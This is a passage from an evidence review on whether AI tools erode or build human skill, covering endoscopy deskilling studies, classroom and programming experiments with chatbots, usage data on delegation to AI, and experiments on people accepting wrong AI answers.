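The decline was also uneven. Rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose decline could easily be chance. The largest falls were at two centres that started with high rates. The most skilled people may lose the most skill, but as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average on their own. In a later exchange of letters, they described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

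### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had AI detectors in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without them. The researchers matched 2,356 procedures done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it, and tracked adenoma detection with a running total that shows whether a doctor is improving or declining. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

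Three years is long enough for a slow decline to appear, but it is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the result but noted that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were highly experienced.)

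The matching may not have made the two groups of patients fully comparable either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggested that the detector might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about 2 cm, so AI would have made little difference to finding them, and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it means such differences could also have affected the study's other results.

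*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

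The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Between those two phases, the rate rose for three of the doctors and fell for the other three.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
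| When doctors worked without AI | On AI-off days, while still using it on others | In rooms without it, while still using it in others | After they had lost it |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Rate without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over three years | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | No comparable figure | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
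| Fall that fits the data | About 2 to 11 points | See below | Up to about 5 points |

The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues planned the trial to detect a five-point change, so it could easily miss a change of two or three points. The Japanese method shows the direction of change better than its size. As a rough guide, comparing the first half of the 2,356 unaided procedures with the second would give a margin of error of about four points either way.

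The Polish and Norwegian confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both studies are consistent with a loss of roughly two to five percentage points from a baseline of 28%. The difference between their estimates could be due to chance. The Norwegian study therefore does not refute the Polish one, although the two together make a loss as large as six points less likely.

The studies may also have measured different things. If the Polish doctors mostly missed tiny adenomas, the Norwegian study would not show a similar loss because its count started at 5 mm. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied less on the AI, which would give them less reason to get worse without it. The AI did not help the experienced ones find more, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it.

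### Lost skill or less effort?

Three months is a very short time to lose a skill after 28 years, and the Polish doctors kept practising without AI, doing 648 of the 1,382 procedures in the second period that way.

Osmani wondered whether the doctors had changed their habits rather than lost their skill. Budzyń and colleagues similarly assume that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They are mostly describing lower effort, one of the four possible causes of a poor unaided score, although their title calls it deskilling.

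Some evidence suggests that doctors search less thoroughly when they expect help from AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to mark a polyp might keep searching less widely when the AI is off. That doctor would miss more adenomas, even if they still recognised every one they looked at.

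Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They suggested that doctors who let AI do some of the spotting may focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter, which they called skill reallocation. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure those other tasks, so it can't show that patients benefited in any way that offset the missed adenomas.

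The Norwegian doctors' rate barely changed after they lost the AI. That would fit lower effort while using it, because effort can recover at once. But most of them did about 100 or more colonoscopies in that last phase, so they could also have regained a lost skill during it, and the average would hide this. The Polish drop came so fast that changed habits seem a better explanation than forgetting, though a change in the patients is also possible. A trial could separate these explanations by switching the AI off on random days, timing how long doctors take to withdraw the scope, and tracking their eye movements.

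### What patients gain while the AI is on

Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may search less carefully than they did before they had AI if they also use it on other days.

A study of American veterans' hospitals avoids most of this problem because its comparison group worked at hospitals that had not received the devices. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 42 randomly selected sites received AI detectors and 97 served as controls. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control sites. The odds ratio was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28), and the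 doctors' specialty and years since qualifying made no clear difference. Half of survey respondents complained of too many false alarms.

Not every study finds a benefit. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), a German trial with ten very experienced examiners, reported rates of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that may be due to chance. Zhou's own hospital tried a detector for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. It is also unclear whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer deaths, since many of the extra ones are very small.

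Even if AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, patients as a whole may still benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in four more patients per 100 than before when the AI is on and six fewer when it is off, roughly the American gain and the Polish loss. If the AI is off 5% of the time, they still find adenomas in about 3.5 more patients per 100 overall. The gain and loss would cancel out only if it were off 40% of the time. The two figures come from different countries and patients, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that lost skill is a greater risk for a clinic that uses AI only on some days than for one where the system rarely fails.

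### Trainees, radiologists and pathologists

The seven less experienced doctors in Norway gained more from AI than their senior colleagues. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI and in 39.5% while they used it, an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). After they lost access to it, the rate was 36.3%, but their patients were older by then, and the adjusted odds ratio compared with the period before AI was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Having used AI apparently made them neither better nor worse at finding polyps without it.

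For doctors who are still learning, a lack of improvement could be a bad sign. The last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, and they might have improved more over that time without AI. The trial can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Okumura and colleagues cite a more encouraging study from 2025, which reported that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. That study used existing records rather than assigning trainees at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

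In radiology, the evidence that AI helps is stronger than the evidence about its effect on skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not test how well the same radiologists would read without AI after years of using it. A lighter workload could also mean less practice, unless radiologists spend the time saved on harder images.

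Sánchez also describes experiments in which wrong AI advice misled doctors, including some trained in how AI works. These experiments show automation bias while doctors are using AI, which can occur without any loss of skill. Of the review's nine main studies, only the Polish one measured how doctors performed without AI after they had got used to it. None did so in radiology or pathology (the examination of tissue for disease). Sánchez chose the studies working alone and did not aim to cover everything, so other such studies may exist, but the fear of deskilling in those two fields still rests largely on analogy.

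### What clinicians expect

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses in the United States said they were concerned about deskilling. These figures come from an Ipsos poll of 203 doctors and 152 nurses, and they measure opinion rather than skill. Wolters Kluwer sells reference tools to clinicians, so it has an interest in how they view AI.

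A larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), asked doctors whose skills they were worried about. It found that 70% were clearly concerned about medical students and residents, about 40% about their colleagues, and only 28% about themselves. Trainees may well be at greater risk, since they have yet to learn what their seniors already know, but that can't explain why doctors worry more about their colleagues than about themselves. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more likely to be concerned about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%).

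Health system leaders disagree about how much a loss of skill matters. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Eric Poon of Duke Health told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was more optimistic. He gave the example of keyhole surgery, where his early worries about the skills younger colleagues lacked had faded as the technology improved.

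## Do people still learn when AI supplies the answers?

The less experienced endoscopists in Norway found more polyps while they had AI, but once they lost it they were about as good as before they had it. There is far more evidence on pupils, students and programmers, because researchers can give them an exam without AI.

### Why practice scores can mislead

Suppose a pupil has 20 algebra problems for homework. Working alone, she solves ten and gets stuck on the rest. With a chatbot, she solves five, copies the other 15 and hands in a perfect sheet. Her score doubles even though she has worked out half as many problems, because it measures the pupil and the chatbot together, as the proofreader's corrected pages did.

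Psychologists separate performance during practice from learning, which they measure later and without help. One can improve while the other declines, even when no machine is involved. People who have to recall an answer make more mistakes during practice than people who reread it, but they often remember more a week later. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties".

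A chatbot can remove both these useful difficulties and useless ones. A pupil who spends an hour stuck because she misread a symbol learns little from that hour, and a short explanation would leave her time for five more problems. So a chatbot could either harm or help learning, and experiments have found both effects.

### Nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in about fifty maths classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones. The three randomly chosen groups differed only in how they practised. One group had its books and notes. The second also had an open chatbot built on the AI model GPT-4. The third had a guided tutor built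 on the same model, with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Books and notes | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Pupils using the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils with only their books, and those using the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, a difference of about five percentage points (95% confidence interval: about one to ten).

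The fall in exam scores does not seem to come from the chatbot's own mistakes. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each practice problem. But pupils did not do clearly worse on exam problems where the chatbot had made more errors of logic in the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils were mostly using it as a crutch. If so, today's more accurate models would raise practice scores further without protecting exam scores.

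The guided tutor prevented the harm, but although its pupils scored more than twice as well during practice as pupils with a textbook, they did no better on the exam. The trial also can't show which of the tutor's features helped, since the tutor both had the right solutions and withheld them from pupils.

Pupils with the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

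### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and analysed data from 1,058 of them. Two experiments used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. For most of a roughly 15-minute session, half of the participants had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then became unavailable without warning, and everyone had three more problems to work on alone, any of which they could skip.

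| Experiment | Solved alone: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first version | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying, so weaker participants were more likely to stay in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a pretest before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

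The AI group had practised less, and may also have tried less hard. The gap can't be deskilling in the usual sense, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by skipping questions. Paying for each correct answer would show how much of the gap was due to effort, as with the proofreader.

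In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so hints may not have caused the better score. The 12% who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, although both had worked unaided. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between people who decline help and those who don't, and similar differences could explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

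### Programmers learning a new library

Professionals also have to learn at work, often while trying to finish a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, so any shortfall would be never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill in the first place). Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

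The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner. That difference may be due to chance, but everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 others ran out of time.

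The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when they supervise a coding agent. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six patterns:

| What they did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
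| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The two best scorers let the AI write their code, as did the four who scored 39%, but then asked it questions about that code. The table can't show that good questions caused good scores, because each row has only two to seven people and the programmers chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

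The assistant in this experiment was a chat window, so people at least had to think about what to type. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from coding agents, which require less thought from the user. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, people who had used coding agents understood their program less well, which fits that expectation.

The best-known study of AI and learning provides much weaker evidence than these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), MIT researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Activity in different brain regions was less closely linked in the ChatGPT users, and many could not quote from the essay they had just produced. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. Critics have objected to the sample size and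 the analysis of the brain recordings, and Liu and colleagues count the study among earlier work limited to small samples. People naturally do less mental work while a machine writes their essay, so the weaker links between brain regions during the task don't show a permanent change in the brain.

### Lessons that went well

The strongest result in the other direction comes from a trial in Sierra Leone by Google and the organisation Fab AI, with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). According to the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini*, teachers were asked to use the AI model Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economic trials, lists 24 classes that did so and 24 control classes.

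After eight weeks, pupils in the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the control group, enough to lift an average pupil above about 60% of that group. Ghahramani equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in these schools.

Gemini gave direct solutions in 2% of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76%. Pupils sought a solution in 25% of their questions in the first week and 10% in the last. Teachers also planned the lessons, set the goals and led discussions, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from theirs. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google has a commercial interest in the result, though it registered its plan for the trial in advance.

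Universities have had similar successes with tutors built for a particular course. In a physics course at Harvard, 194 students each took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group work. They averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The exams were mostly supervised and taken with pen and paper, so the gain wasn't just from students getting better at using AI.

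AI tutors can also match human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial in which human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before pupils saw them, and approved 76% with little or no editing. These pupils then succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone and 56% for those with fixed hints.

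Some workers have learned from AI without anyone trying to teach them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-service agents whose software suggested replies during chats, and found that the suggestions raised the number of problems they solved by about 15%. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for some time still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. Faster chats are not necessarily better, but the software had learned from the company's best agents, so its suggestions gave the others examples of expert replies throughout the day.

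Other office experiments have found no such benefit. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which AI helped people write documents such as performance reviews, but the next pieces they wrote without it were no better. In another, consultants without technical training used AI to do data analysis that they could not later do without it.

Go players are an unusual case because they were already experts. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of moves by professionals in games from 1950 to 2021. Move quality rose markedly after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a world champion, and players tried more new moves. Professionals can't consult a program during a game, so they made these moves unaided. They study with programs between games, when they can choose a move, compare it with the program's move and work out the reason for any difference.

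The Go study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Memorised openings may also explain part of the improvement, since later work found the largest gains early in the game. The researchers judged moves with a superhuman program, so a player who copied AI openings would score well without necessarily understanding them. Still, the moves led to wins more often, and nothing suggests that the players got worse.

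### Thirty instructors in Maryland

The University of Maryland tried the simplest policy, which is to give students a course chatbot and leave them to it. In autumn 2025 its researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors to offer an AI study assistant or not, in courses with about 2,500 undergraduates. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports lower final grades and less activity on the university's course website in the classes that had it. (Jing Liu, who led this study, is not the Liu of the fractions experiments.)

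*AI la facultate*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that students with access to an AI assistant scored 4.12 points out of 100 lower than students without it in other sections of the same course, a statistically significant difference. Across the whole sample, the difference was 2.88 points and could have been due to chance. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and around 40% of those used it just once.

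If only the students who opened the assistant were affected, each would have had to lose about 28 points to bring the average down by four, so the assistant itself is very unlikely to have caused most of the drop. Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggested that offering the tool signalled that AI was acceptable, so students turned to other chatbots. Maryland Today also reports that students may have visited their instructors less often. With only 30 instructors, the two groups may also have differed by chance in how well they taught or how strictly they marked.

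The students sent the assistant 3,460 requests. Almost three quarters were for direct answers, solutions or explanations, and only 0.7% were for feedback on work they had already done. Playtech does not separate explanations from answers, so the first figure doesn't show how many students were avoiding the work. Final grades usually include coursework, so they are not a pure measure of unaided performance.

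A smaller comparison found no measurable difference in exam scores. CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes two economics classes in Massachusetts with the same lectures and exams. One class could use AI, with guidance, and had to disclose when it did, while the other could not use it. The class with AI was more satisfied. Two classes are too few to detect a modest effect on scores in either direction.

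### Answers, explanations and a reason to read them

Averaging these results would not be much use. Sawchuk (2026) reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* that Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at an Indiana community college, audited 14 meta-analyses that had found AI to be good for learning and judged all of them unreliable. They mixed very different tools, pupils and measures. One combined primary-school sports lessons with simulations for medical students.

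In November 2026, a more selective review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could properly test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand something than when it produced their work, although neither use helped consistently. In Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, compared asking whether AI is good for learning to asking the same about paper.

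*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper described by the education think tank FutureEd, reports a similar pattern in ordinary homework on an online maths platform. Some of the platform's problems consist of text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, and others depend on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and did relatively worse on them in supervised tests. This was not an experiment, so something else could have affected the text problems, but comparing problems within the same platform rules out many general explanations, such as the pandemic.

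The trials don't support a general rule that tutors should hold back the answer. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation later did better than those who first got encouragement and hints. An answer with its reasoning is a worked example, which teachers have long used.

It is also not clear that learners must attempt the problem first. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read alone. Two American studies in the Stanford review found no significant benefit from making students try a task first or from offering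 help before they asked. In a Spanish study, students had better reading scores when a system controlled when they could use AI than when they had free access, but did no better than students without AI.

The learner's goal may matter as much as the order of events. Fischer's students were preparing for an exam that rewarded good results, so they had a reason to understand what the tutor told them. The Turkish pupils got marks for the practice problems as well as for the exam, which made copying worthwhile. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. People who want to finish will take the answer and move on, because they have less reason to read the explanation than people who expect to need the skill. The Go players would also fit this pattern. But it is only a pattern, and the studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would give people the same chatbot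 but reward half of them for the finished work and half for a later exam.

Researchers would have missed most of the harm if they had not tested people without AI, though such testing does not itself make people learn more. The open chatbot in Turkey was a success when judged by practice scores. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes an experiment in which AI improved Brazilian middle-school pupils' work on their first creative task. The advantage disappeared when they lost the tool, and those who had relied on it most then did worse than pupils who had never had it.

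### After the first week

Most of these tests took place within minutes or hours of the lesson. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the people who gave up on fractions would have recovered by the next day. Some of the positive American studies in the Stanford review retested students three days to a week later and found that the gains had lasted. Another, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), found the clearest sign of a lasting benefit when pupils also had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. Even this effect was only marginally significant, and it was concentrated in material the pupils had practised.

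A few studies cover longer periods, but none settles the question. In Brazil, Barcaui (2025) gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they studied a topic with or without ChatGPT, and those who used it remembered less. The Sierra Leone trial taught pupils for eight weeks and the Maryland study lasted a semester, but neither has reported results from a year later. The customer-service and Go studies followed people for months or years but did not assign anyone to do without AI. Walker and colleagues found no evidence either way on whether AI tools produce long-term learning gains.

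Longer trials will be hard to run because people in the comparison group can use a chatbot on their own. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment, about a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about a quarter, so they switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. That was feasible with 52 people working for an hour, but it would be impractical with a few thousand students doing homework for a year.

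## Are people becoming passive consumers of what AI produces?

A passive consumer of AI output neither shapes it nor checks it. The programmers who used AI against Shen and Tamkin's instructions were eager to use it, but that doesn't make them passive. Researchers can learn a good deal about how people shape the output from records of what they type into AI systems, but much less about whether they check it. To study checking, researchers usually have to give people wrong answers and count how many they accept.

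### How often people hand over a whole task

Anthropic and OpenAI both use software to classify their users' conversations. In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user asks its AI model Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. For example, the user might just ask Claude to translate a document, or ask for an edit and then for a more casual tone. Anthropic counts all other conversations as augmentation, including those where the user develops a text with Claude, asks it to check their work, or asks it to explain something.

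Anthropic reported that about half of the use of its chat service, Claude.ai, was automated in 2025. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, the figure was 77%. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that collaborative use of the chat service had risen slightly by February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give a bare instruction, and more likely to go back and forth over a piece of work. If people became more passive the longer they used AI, one would expect the reverse. But the early users were a more technical group, and people who got little out of Claude may have left.

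OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into asking for information, getting the chatbot to do something, and expressing a view or feeling. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts these at 49%, 40% and 11% of all messages, with "doing" at 56% of messages about work. The contrast persists in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT do a task at work as outside it, where asking is still more common. Neither asking nor doing is passive in itself. Someone who asks whether a rash is serious and believes the answer has checked less than someone who has ChatGPT reformat a table and looks over the result.

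Agents take over much larger pieces of work than chatbots do, but fewer people use them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's agent Codex with ChatGPT in June 2026, measuring output in tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write.

| Users of ChatGPT or Codex | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output |
|---|---:|---:|
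| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Agents produced most of the output for organisations, but more than four in five people in those organisations hadn't used one that month. An agent produces far more text per request than a chatbot, so token counts overstate how many people delegate. The number of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January, so agents' share of output and the share of people using them are probably higher by now.

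### Delegating and still deciding

People who delegate a task may still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. An AI classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. The library analyst would be dividing the work in a similar way if she decided to compare branches by cost per visit and left the formulas and charts to the agent.

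People who knew more about the task delegated more at a time. A typical request from a novice led the agent to take about five actions and write 600 words, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or better. The comparison is partly circular, because the classifier rated expertise by how precisely people gave directions and what they asked the agent to verify, so in effect people who supervised well got better results. The figures also leave out sessions that run with nobody typing, which are a substantial share of use. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that users have stopped thinking when an agent works for a long stretch.

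Counting messages can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's June report found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, whereas the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A single prompt might contain a detailed outline and pages of notes, or just a topic.

Even conscientious supervisors eventually run out of time to review what AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead, they built tools to keep track of the agents. Such "meta-work", which includes setting up and supervising AI systems, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the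 next spring, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, which could mean that people were keeping control of the work or that finished work was going unread. Few workplaces use AI this heavily, so Anthropic's experience is at most an early indication of what others may face.

In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers were linked to their usage records, 68% said they learned more with AI. People who delegated heavily were about as likely to say so as other users. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill. The Turkish pupils who learned less with an open chatbot didn't realize it.

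### Accepting wrong answers

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known survey on how people check AI output. It collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers who used it at least weekly. The workers said they had thought critically in about 60% of the examples. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Many said their effort had shifted from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into their work.

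All of this is self-reported in a single survey, so it can't show that AI made anyone think less. Some of the trust may also have been deserved, since a worker loses nothing by skipping the critical thinking when AI shortens a lunch invitation.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, the three-round study of problem-solving, is much weaker evidence. It had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all from one German institute, and no comparison group. Daily AI use rose from 11 of the 21 people in the first round to 22 of the 23 in the last. Thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT, then working on the result became the most common routine. Three people described it in the first round and nine in the last, which hardly suggests passivity, but this is also self-reported. The only objective measure was four maths problems, on which accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest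 to 48% on the hardest, a pattern that hard problems would produce with or without AI.

To test what people do when AI is wrong, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others, and they did so on more than half of the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

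Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer instead of working one out. Accuracy scores can't fully establish that, since someone who tried to check the answer and failed would score the same as someone who never tried. But when people were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each one, the share of faulty advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost. They still accepted more than half of it, but the increase suggests that lack of effort was part of the reason people had followed faulty advice.

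Surrendering can also be a reasonable choice. In that first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects held generally, access would raise average accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time, and by 21 points if it was right 90% of the time. People would be worse off if its few errors were the serious ones, or if they couldn't tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one.

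*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can tell when an AI assistant is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

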